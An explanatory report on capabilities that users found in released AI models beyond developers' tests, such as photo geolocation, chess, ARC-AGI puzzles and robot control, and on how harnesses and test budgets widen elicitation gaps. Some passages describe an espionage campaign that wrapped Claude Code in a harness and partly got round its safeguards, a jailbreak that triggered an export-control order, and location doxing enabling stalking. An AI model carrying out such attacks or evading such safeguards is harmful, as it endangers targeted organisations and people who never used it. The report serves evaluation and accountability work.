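# Who answers for capabilities that users discover after an AI model is released

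## What it means to discover a capability after release

Companies that train large AI models test them before release, but users still find capabilities that the tests missed. An unevaluated capability is something people can get a released model to do that its developer never measured or badly underestimated. These discoveries are routine because users can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, and no company can test every request in advance. Many of these capabilities are useful, but some hurt people, and it is then unclear who should have looked for the capability, who should have warned of it, who has to fix it and who pays for the harm.

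Users can discover a capability within a day of a model's release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025. By the next afternoon, the technology news site BGR (2025) was describing a craze for using o3 to work out where photographs were taken. Users had found that it could do this from the picture alone, zooming in and cropping to read shop signs, street markings and menus. The journalist Kelsey Piper got it to identify where a nondescript photo of a beach was taken.

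OpenAI tested whether o3 would refuse to name the people in a photograph, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). The model refused every plain request and 95% of the deliberately tricky ones. OpenAI reports no test of whether the model could tell where those people were. Five weeks after the release, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, demonstrated that ability at a conference on geospatial intelligence. She said that the models had not been explicitly trained for such work and that OpenAI was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do" (Via Satellite, *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models*, 2025).

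### The model, its surroundings and the people involved

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers fixed by training. People use it through surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the parts of this software: standing instructions, an interface, safety filters, search, and connections to other programs. Often the harness also runs a loop, carrying out actions that the model's output calls for and feeding the results back in as new input. One model can support very different systems depending on the harness. OpenAI shipped o3 with tools for cropping and transforming images during its reasoning, so in the photo case the developer itself had supplied the harness in which users found the ability.

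Elicitation means drawing a capability out of a model, whether by prompting, a better harness, more computing time or further training. Piper did this by prompting. Whenever o3 guessed a location wrongly, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to a set of instructions that grew very long and became famous. The instructions probably had no effect. *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (Goedecke, 2026) tested o3 on 200 photographs with the long prompt and with a short plain one. The median error was 102 km with the long prompt and 83 km with the short one, and about the same number of guesses landed within 25 km (59 and 58). Anyone who simply asked would have found the ability, and a developer's failure to notice such an ability is much harder to excuse than a failure to notice one that takes months of engineering to reach.

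A developer's control over a model after release depends on how the developer released it. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US export-control order. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode in detail. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and run a copy on their own machine. The developer can neither recall those copies nor see how people use them.

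Five parties are involved, and an invented case shows how they relate. OpenAI, the developer, trains a model that can work out where a photograph was taken. A start-up, the harness builder, builds a program that sends the model every picture from a social media account and checks each guess against a map. A dating site, the deployer, buys the program and offers it to members as a way to verify profiles. One member, the user, runs it on pictures of a former girlfriend who has moved away. She is the injured third party, and she never used the product, agreed to its terms of service or read a warning.

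In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, many of them selfies or pictures of private homes, and asked leading models where each was taken. On average, the reasoning models' first guess fell within 1,850 feet of the true location about 12% of the time, roughly twice the rate of the untrained people the researchers hired for comparison. California law treats a person's location as sensitive when it is known to within that distance. The success rate is low, but a stalker with forty pictures of one woman needs only a few accurate guesses. *Not Where You Think* (2026) names stalking, harassment and physical surveillance among the likely consequences, and adds that this kind of search no longer needs any specialised tool.

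One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, developed o3, built its harness in ChatGPT and deployed it there. The roles are still worth distinguishing because different firms fill them for many products, and each firm knows and controls something that the others do not.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A capability score describes a model in a particular configuration, with a given prompt, set of tools and number of attempts, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone. OpenAI tested whether o3 could break into an imitation of a small online retailer's computer network and steal data. The model failed when given only the goal, and failed again when also given a rough plan, but succeeded fairly reliably when the testers gave it part of the code for a solution. All three results are accurate, and none is the single correct measure of o3's ability.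 *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe model abilities, says that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers drew the capability out is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Suppose a developer tests its new model on 100 photographs, allowing one guess each and no tools. The model names the right street for 20 of them, and the developer publishes a score of 20%. Months later, a harness builder gives the same model four guesses per photograph and adds a program that compares each guess with street-level imagery and keeps the one that fits. The new system gets 60 right. Both scores are correct, and the model itself has not changed. The 40-point difference is the elicitation gap, which measures how far the developer's tests fell short of what others later got the model to do.

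Repetition alone could account for nearly all of it. If each guess has an independent chance *p* of being right, then the chance that at least one of *k* guesses is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and with *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 4 that comes to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The formula needs two things that a real task may not supply. There has to be some way of telling a right guess from a wrong one, or the extra guesses are useless. And the guesses have to be independent. If the model recognises the same 20 streets every time and is hopeless on the other 80, four tries still yield 20. So the developer could not have worked out the 60 from the 20. It would have had to run the larger test.

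Evaluators call their results lower bounds because a success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that it did not do it under those conditions. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that other prompts, longer runs, further training or different scaffolding could bring out more capability than its tests had, and it repeated the warning almost word for word in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, also treats its published figures as lower bounds, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) set out to give models more computing time and repeated attempts, but it still presents its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple harness throughout.

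A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that scores 20% might be capable of 25% or 95%, and no one can tell which from the score alone. Researchers have measured some of these gaps, and they vary widely.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are genuine, and some are not. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI cautioned that the score may be too high because some of the old flaws were probably in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and got in by recalling a different one. Riegler and colleagues found a larger error. An automated grader judged that 40% of their attempts to extract harmful material from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, had succeeded. One of the researchers read the answers the grader had marked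 as harmful and found nothing in them that a person could use.

The extra performance may not belong to the model at all, which affects who should answer for it. Riegler and colleagues also built a system around a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, and tested it on a program in which they had planted nine security flaws. The full system found all nine. When they removed the parts they had written by hand, such as the pattern-matching rules and a stock of ready-made test inputs, the model on its own could not trigger any of them. They conclude that a capability belongs to the model, the harness and the test procedure together. The experiment is small, and they had tuned the system against those same nine flaws, but it shows that "the model turned out to be able to do X" can be a misdescription. In the invented example, if four guesses and a simple check produce the 60%, the developer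 could have found that out itself by testing longer. But if most of the improvement comes from the map-matching program, the start-up has made something new.

### Untested, underestimated, or known and guarded

When users discover a capability after release, people usually say that "nobody knew the model could do that", a phrase that covers situations that put the developer in very different positions.

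Sometimes nobody tested for the ability, or the developer tested for it and got too low a figure, as with the 20% above. In other cases, the developer knew about the ability and trained the model to refuse, but a user got around the refusal. Prompts designed to do this are called jailbreaks.

Photo location was partly untested and partly underestimated. OpenAI had measured it two years earlier on a previous model. *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that the model could generally get no closer than the right city, and noted that such an ability could expose people who do not want others to know where they are. OpenAI had therefore identified the danger and had a test for it, but by its published account it did not run that test on o3, and the old reassuring result was out of date. A check would not have been a large undertaking. Goedecke's benchmark took him about six hours and $15,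 though he had a newer model to do most of the work, and o3 had cost about five times as much at launch. A result for one model is also a poor guide to whether its successor will be better or worse. Goedecke found that two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, were markedly worse at the task than o3, with median errors of around 160 km.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic looks more like a case of a failed safeguard on a known ability than the discovery of a new one. Anthropic had announced in April that a preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. As Anthropic understood it, the order was prompted by a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. People then argued about how much the jailbreak had added, since Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without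 one. Even here, the line between bypassing a safeguard and discovering an ability is a little blurred, because programmers routinely ask for bugs to be fixed.

The subject here is untested and underestimated capabilities. These may have no safeguards, because nobody thought there was anything to guard against. Cases where users defeat existing safeguards raise separate questions, mostly about how strong safeguards have to be.

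### Four things "answering" can mean

Responsibility for an unevaluated capability usually doesn't belong to a single person or organization, because it involves at least four separate jobs.

Testing means looking for the ability, and before release only the developer and those it gives access can do it. After release, the harness builder is often better placed to test, since the developer has never seen the harness. Warning means telling people what the tests covered and what has been discovered since. A user may well be the first to have something to warn about, as the o3 users were, but it is far from obvious that users are obliged to report what they find. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, so printing one in the dating site's terms of service doesn't help the woman in the photographs.

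Correcting means changing the model, adding a filter or cutting off access. The developer of a hosted model can do all of this within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make people switch to it, though a deployer can still take down its own service. Paying means compensating whoever was hurt, and the payer need not be whoever failed at one of the other jobs. A legal system might make the developer pay because the developer can get insurance, or the deployer because the victim can find the deployer, without deciding that either was careless.

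Riegler and colleagues also divide these responsibilities among different parties. They argue that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should assess it, which in their experiment meant the harness builder. They expect the developer to publish its test results as lower bounds, disclose the test conditions, and keep monitoring wherever it still can. They leave regulators to decide who pays when a harness causes harm.

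### New uses and new capabilities

Medicine has long divided up these jobs in its treatment of off-label use, which is prescribing an approved drug for a condition, patient group or dose that the regulator did not approve. The drug is unchanged, but nobody has shown the regulator that it is safe and effective for that use.

Using a released model in a way its developer never tested resembles off-label use of a drug, for which the law has detailed rules. But untested use of a model can involve either a known capability or a newly discovered one. Suppose a developer publishes a score for how well its model translates from Spanish, and a hospital starts using the model to translate discharge instructions. That is a new use of a known capability. The hospital can look up the score, see that it came from newspaper articles, and ask whether it will hold for drug doses. In contrast, o3's ability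 to work out where a photo was taken was a newly discovered capability, and its system card had no score for it.

A doctor who prescribes off-label is in mostly the same position as the hospital. She can read what the regulator approved, so she knows when she is going beyond it, and she can reason from trial results for other patients. The people who uploaded holiday pictures to o3 in April 2025 had no comparable information, and OpenAI didn't seem to have any either, judging by o3's system card.

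## Cases in which users found what developers had not tested

The craze for working out where photographs were taken was one of a series of such cases. Since 2022, users have repeatedly got released models to do things for which the developers had published no tests, or to do things far better than anyone had measured. The effort involved varied widely. Some users typed a sentence, others spent days writing software or connected the model to a robot, and one group built a hacking operation.

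### Found by asking

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI was selling access to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested it on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right when they asked directly for the answer. Its score rose to 78.7% when they started its reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and fed that reasoning back with a request for the final number. On GSM8K, a harder set of school math problems, the same sentence raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

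The people who discovered this worked at the University of Tokyo and at Google, a competitor of OpenAI, and used the same paid access as other customers. Researchers already knew that a model reasons better after seeing a few worked examples. But the paper that introduced that method did not report how models did without examples, so there was no baseline that might have surprised readers. The 78.7% score was still well below the 93% the model reached when given eight worked examples with the reasoning spelled out.

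Some of the gains in the paper are less impressive than they look. One test describes several people who each flip a coin or leave it alone, then asks whether the coin is still heads up. The plain prompt scored 12.8% and the step-by-step prompt 91.4%. But guessing should get about half of these right, so a score of 12.8% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for the answer, the plain score rose to 53.8%. With the same change, the gap on MultiArith remained large (22.7% against 79.3%), while on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems the step-by-step prompt made little difference. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends partly on how poor the first prompt was.

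On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that writes text on request. That night, the programmer Grant Slatton posted that it played chess at an Elo rating of about 1800. It beat a level of the chess program Stockfish that he put at 1700 and lost respectably to the next level, at 2000. Slatton (2023) was correcting his earlier report that a chess bot he had tried to build on GPT-4, hoping for a rating of about 1000, had "totally failed".

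Elo is the rating system that chess players use. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average take this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 1800 would win about 99 games in 100 against one rated 1000. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are different models. Slatton suspected that the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant had hurt performance in the earlier attempt.

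In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) brought out the model's skill at chess by making the game look like a document. He gave the model the moves so far, in the notation that chess databases use, and had it predict what came next. Within four days of the release, he had put a bot online for anyone to challenge, and he lost to it himself. He also found that the skill depended on the game looking normal. When a bizarre but legal sequence of moves led to the same position as a normal game, the model did only half as well at finding the right continuation.

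Early reports overstated how reliable the model was. Slatton saw no illegal moves, and Carlini saw none in a few thousand moves. Mathieu Acher then ran hundreds of games for *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023). He estimated a rating of about 1750, close to Slatton's figure, but found illegal moves in 16% of the games. Reports could also underestimate a model's ability. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that people underrated ChatGPT's chess, and estimated its rating at about 1000 with the right prompt. Its author later added a note that this estimate was also too low.

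OpenAI had some reason to expect that its model could play chess. In a research paper that December, it disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games in the database notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024) quotes the passage in a post about later attempts to get GPT-4o, a chat model, to play chess. Giving the model three examples of valid moves helped a great deal, as did having it repeat the whole game before each move. With these prompts, GPT-4o came close to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The disclosure is only suggestive, because it concerns a different model from the one Slatton tested. Still, a company that knows what is in its training data is better placed to guess what a model might be able to do than users, who don't have that information.

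Photo location needed less skill than either of these. The programmer Simon Willison typed "Guess where this photo was taken", as he recounts in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025). He first had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, because otherwise it used details about him from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's earlier test, GPT-4V had rarely got closer than the right city, but o3 was competing with experts. Willison (2025) describes a match between o3 and Sam Patterson, who was just short of the top division in GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing where a street scene is. The model won narrowly over five rounds because, although its guess was better in only two, it was much closer in those two. Patterson then planted false coordinates in the image files. The model detected that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok while the picture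 showed coffee country in the Andes.

PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) tested ChatGPT on eight pictures and got five right answers, but warned that it gave the wrong answers just as confidently. OpenAI described the ability to the press as part of the new models' visual reasoning, and said the models were trained to refuse requests for private information. That training may help somewhat when a user asks who is in a picture, but it does little when a user asks where the picture was taken, because a tourist and a stalker would ask the same question.

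In mathematics, users sometimes did not fully understand what the model had produced. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that in 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and no advanced mathematical training, solved a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, he used a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro and did not know which problem he had solved. The proof used a method that no mathematician had thought of.

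OpenAI could not have scored the model on this problem in advance as it would on a school problem, because an open problem has no answer key. It could have run the model on the problem and asked a mathematician to read the result, but there are a great many open problems, and someone has to check every plausible-looking proof. Thousands of users willingly share that work for free.

Several of the best-known results of 2026 don't belong in this section, though people often mention them with Price's. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, but Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* makes clear that the model was internal and unavailable to the public. In July Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebraic geometry. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old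 Mathematical Idea* notes that he works at Anthropic, which makes the model. A third kind of result is not quite a discovery. The research group Epoch AI cites the mathematician Terence Tao on how far existing literature may have contaminated a problem. At one extreme, the model reproduced from its training data a solution that somebody had published years ago.

### Found by building

Other abilities emerged only after someone did substantial engineering. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, had said that "even children can do them but LLMs [large language models] cannot".

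*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reports a score of 50% on 100 of ARC-AGI's public test puzzles, with three guesses allowed per puzzle. For each puzzle, Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs as attempts at the puzzle's rule. He ran the programs on the example grids, kept those that got the examples right, and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. The best earlier score on a comparably hard set was 34%. The work took him about six days.

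With 1,024 programs per puzzle, his first prompt scored 25% and his best prompt 30%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. Pooling 5,120 programs from four versions of the prompt gave 37%. He then showed GPT-4o the output of its most promising programs and had it fix them, which raised the score to 50%. He estimated that the first prompt alone would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%, nearly 200 times as many as he used. The method depends on the examples in each puzzle, which provide a way to tell right programs from wrong ones.

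Greenblatt used more than a thousand times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entrants, so part of the lead over 34% came from the extra computing. He also doubted that the gain would carry over to more realistic tasks. Some readers made the more basic objection that a human had studied the benchmark and devised a method for beating it, and GPT-4o had only filled in the details. Greenblatt's post answers this fairly well. Nobody could solve these puzzles by picking from several thousand random programs, so the model must already have been producing programs close to the right one. The 50% score is the combined result of the model and Greenblatt's software.

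OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-4o covered exam questions, mathematics and coding. The response to Greenblatt came from people outside OpenAI. The benchmark's organisers listed a version of his method that wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle and scored 43%. When OpenAI later released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, ARC Prize remarked that its scores rose with extra computing much as Greenblatt's had. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how another entrant read Greenblatt's post, applied the idea to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and took first place.

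In the autumn of 2026, users also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could control robots. OpenAI had released it on 3 September and advertised it as a model that could operate a computer. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes launch demonstrations with legal documents, a government website and 3D models of a house and a car transmission, but none with robots. The week after the release, Thijs Simonian gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good copy. Simonian works on robotics at OpenAI, so this was not really an outside discovery, but other people were finding the same thing. They had Astra slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot. For a while it ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for controlling robots.

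Language models had helped control robots since 2022, but mostly by making plans that other software turned into movements. Astra could itself specify the gripper's exact positions, but it was very slow, stopping for seconds at a time to work out the next movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that it was "not very useful" yet.

The robotics company XDOF tested OpenAI's models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time in November, as the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The difference is not an elicitation gap, because the model changed between the two tests, but a user who relied on the limits seen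 in September would have been wrong by November.

The newer model still has strange gaps in its ability. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), it controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, after practising each task and keeping its own notes and code. It was perfect at the toy piano and the abacus, but neither it nor any other model tested got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. OpenAI responded by advertising the robotics results. Its developer account reposted XDOF's result, and its president, Greg Brockman, praised the model's performance in robotics.

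### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it disclosed two months later (Fortune, 2025). The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, had built a harness around Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and used it to automate much of a hacking operation against roughly thirty organisations. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, lists government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers among the targets, and says the attackers broke into a small number of them.

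Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company then investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, notified organisations the attackers had hit, and worked with the authorities. All of this depended on Claude being a hosted model.

This case only partly belongs with the others, because Anthropic knew that people might use Claude for hacking, and the attackers were partly getting around its safeguards against that. But nobody had publicly measured how much of a real campaign the model could carry out when skilled people built the software around it. Anthropic wrote that it had expected such abilities to develop, but that the speed with which they had done so at scale stood out. The account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had reasons both to warn people and to look vigilant.

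In this case, the attackers built the harness, deployed the system and used it themselves. They were plainly most at fault, but victims had the least chance of reaching them. That left Anthropic as the only party that could both see the campaign and stop it.

### Who gained, who was hurt and who could act

Findings that needed only a prompt spread almost at once, because the finder could share the whole method in a post. Greenblatt's method took more work to copy, but he published his code. The people behind the espionage campaign, by contrast, had every reason to hide the ability they had found, and the public learned of it only when Anthropic chose to disclose it.

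In most of these cases, the finder gained something and third parties lost little. Kojima and colleagues got an influential paper, Price got a theorem, and OpenAI got free publicity for its robots. Two cases matter far more for deciding who should bear the losses. ChatGPT's ability to work out where a photo was taken exposes people who have never used it, and the organisations that the hackers broke into had no part in the decision to build or release Claude Code. Anthropic could ban a handful of abusive accounts without affecting its other customers, but OpenAI would have had to take photo location away from millions of people to keep it from a few. OpenAI kept the ability and demonstrated it at a conference.

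These cases are easier because the models were all hosted, so their developers could still act. The cases provide little evidence about what happens when users find a dangerous ability in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

These cases are also a skewed sample, because people record striking results and seldom write up odd experiments that fail. Slatton did write up his failure with GPT-4, but it turned out to be poor evidence about what OpenAI's models could do. Harmful discoveries can also go unrecorded, because the finder hides them and the developer may never notice. Nobody can therefore work out from a list like this how often testing misses something. For mathematics, Epoch AI partly addresses the problem by fixing the set of open problems in advance, running every attempt under disclosed conditions and reporting all the results, including failures. For other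 abilities, the nearest equivalent is an experiment that holds the model fixed and changes only how people use it.

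## How well testing before release predicts what users can draw out

Researchers measure an elicitation gap by running the same model on the same tasks several times and changing only the harness, the prompt or the computing budget. The results vary widely. In some experiments, a better harness added almost nothing to what the developer's training had already achieved. In others, the same model failed most of a test in one harness and passed most of it in another.

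### A common unit for improvements

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a math test and ten points on a hacking test can represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such gains into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing *C*, and someone later improves its score with a new technique. Let *C′* be the amount of training computing that would have produced the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

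*C′* / *C*

Google's PaLM models provide an example. One had 62 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and another had 540 billion. On GSM8K, the school math problems from the step-by-step experiments, researchers showed the smaller model a few worked solutions with the reasoning spelled out. This raised its score by more than switching to the larger model did. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the text cancels out and leaves

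*C′* / *C* ≈ 540 / 62 ≈ 9

A prompt that anyone could type therefore improved results about as much as nine times as much training would have. That figure is probably too high, because Google had trained the larger model on too little text for its size, which left it weaker than it should have been for the computing used to train it. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they got smaller gains.

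Most of the surveyed techniques had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The computing to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so very few organisations could have produced a better model from scratch, but a great many could afford to improve an existing one.

However, the gains are often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools, had a gain above 20 on math and factual questions but did not get significantly better at translation. The measure also does not work when a bare model cannot do the task at all. Ten times more training will not give a model a way to run code, and much of what a harness does is supply tools of this kind.

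### Small gains after good training

In an early experiment in 2024, METR put together 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server or answering a question that needed some web browsing, and tested models that are now long out of date. The raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded about 5% of the time in a simple harness that let it run commands and short programs. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded about 30% of the time in the same harness. METR put the gain at 26 points, about as much as it got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

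METR then tried to improve the result by changing the harness. It added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and it reworked the prompts. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose the best. With these changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each figure had a margin of error of about six points.

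The small gain is more believable because METR had kept these tasks out of its development work, so it could not have tuned the harness to them. But METR had only limited access to the model, and few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities. It still expected that people could draw substantially more out of the model. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one, so a tester can easily underestimate a model by choosing the wrong harness.

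Several comparisons from 2026 also found small effects. *ShellBench* (2026) ran 18 models in each of five harnesses on everyday tasks. For the median model, the best harness scored 8.3 points higher than the worst. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found differences of two or three points between three harnesses on research tasks. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two coding models in three harnesses and found differences of at most eight points, most of which could have been due to chance. The amount of text used varied far more. One harness used up to 40 times as much per solved task as another, so the choice of harness may affect who can afford to use a model for a task even when it barely changes what the model can do.

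These papers often add that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of harness. In *ShellBench*, the gap between the best and worst models in the same harness was typically 47.9 points. That comparison is useful to a customer choosing a product, but not to a developer, who has already built the model and needs to know how much other people can raise its score. The large gap between models also depends heavily on including weak ones. Among the five highest-scoring models in *ShellBench*, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

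### Large gains and where they come from

Other results show much larger differences. Liu and colleagues built AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. According to Riegler and colleagues, Liu's team compared publicly ranked harnesses using the same model on 89 tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal, and pass rates ranged from about 20% to 80%.

A range that wide must include some very poor harnesses. In Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, a ranking for the same benchmark, the top ten harnesses built around Claude Opus scored between 65.6% and 84.3%. A developer that had tested with the tenth-best would have underestimated the model by about 19 points. The error would have reached 60 points only if the developer had used one of the worst published harnesses.

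The spread between harnesses can therefore be much wider than the elicitation gap, which depends on the harness the developer tested in. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports public results from one benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal outside harness, and 49.6% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. The scores differ by almost 16 points, but if OpenAI had tested GPT-5 in Codex CLI, it would already have had the higher one.

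The best harness differs from model to model, so developers cannot solve the problem by testing in whichever one ranks first. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four harnesses on those 89 tasks. MiniMax scored 18 points higher in the OpenCode harness than in DeepAgents, and other models did best in other harnesses. *Harness Effect* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 pairs of results, each comparing the same model on the same benchmark in two harnesses. The median difference was 15.6 points and the largest was 48.

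One training experiment helps explain how both sets of results can be right. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a system that trains a model by trial and error inside a given harness. Polar raised one model's score by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness the model's developer had made for it, but by as much as 22.6 points in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The most likely explanation is that the developer had already drawn out nearly everything the model could do in Qwen Code, but much less of what it could do in Codex.

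### Tests that stop too early

Some of the apparent effect of a harness comes from how much time and computing the tester allows. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving OpenAI models from one harness to another, on a repaired version of the same terminal benchmark, cut accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap. The models could do the work in the second harness but had run out of time.

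The researchers had found defects in 28 of the 89 original tasks, and fixing them raised scores by as much as 12 points. Anthropic found a similar problem in the computers that run the tests. Its engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same, and success rates rose as they loosened the limit on computing resources from strict to none. Under a strict limit, a momentary jump in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and the test then records a failure.

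Repeated attempts help too. In *ShellBench*, a single attempt succeeded 42.9% of the time on average, and at least one of three succeeded 59.9% of the time. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the figure for three attempts would be about 81% (1 − 0.571³). It was lower because the extra attempts often repeated the same failure.

When a model succeeds only rarely, what a tester reports can depend on the number of attempts. In April 2026, according to Riegler and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute had an Anthropic preview model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first to complete it at all. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who tried once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who tried three times would still have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures.

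Developers can reduce all of these errors by spending more on testing. A company that spent little is therefore less credible if it later claims that nobody could have known about a capability.

### What the harness or the people bring

In other cases, testing the model for longer would not have helped, because the capability depended on components outside the model. In the experiment where Riegler and colleagues' full system found all nine planted flaws, the small model alone pointed to two of the faulty lines of code but named the right type of flaw for only one. The inputs it wrote to crash the program contained placeholder text and cut-off commands. In the full system, pattern matching and a stock of hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws. The researchers credited one flaw to the model, but a conventional component had already found it.

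A developer that tested this model and reported that the model could not find security flaws would have been right. The researchers did not vary the model's size, so the experiment cannot show how much a larger model would have depended on the same harness.

Results can also depend on the people using the model. Lin describes two trials in which doctors worked through the same written cases, and researchers scored them in the same way. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than doctors using conventional resources, which was not a significant difference, even though GPT-4 working alone beat the doctors with conventional resources by 16 points.

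In the second trial, the doctor and the model instead assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. A hospital that had seen only the first trial could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 was not worth buying. OpenAI would have had trouble predicting either result from tests of the model alone, because both depended on how the doctors and the model shared the work.

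### Which tasks fit which reading

Harnesses seem to add little when the developer has trained the model hard on that kind of task, the test harness works well and the test budget is large. Coding is the clearest example, because developers sell it and can grade much of it automatically. Harnesses add much more when the model otherwise lacks something the task requires, such as a way to run code, reach another computer or check its own answers. They also add more when the test budget was small, or when the builder has tuned the harness to the tasks on the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) includes a harness that was improved automatically on the same coding tasks later used to grade it, and warns that this harness did not compete with the others on equal terms.

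Most of the 2026 measurements come from coding and other computer work, where developers have done the most training, so the gap between test results and what users can draw out is probably smaller there than elsewhere. Users made several of their best-known discoveries in areas like chess, photographs and robot arms, for which developers had published few or no tests. Nobody has comparable figures for abilities of that kind.

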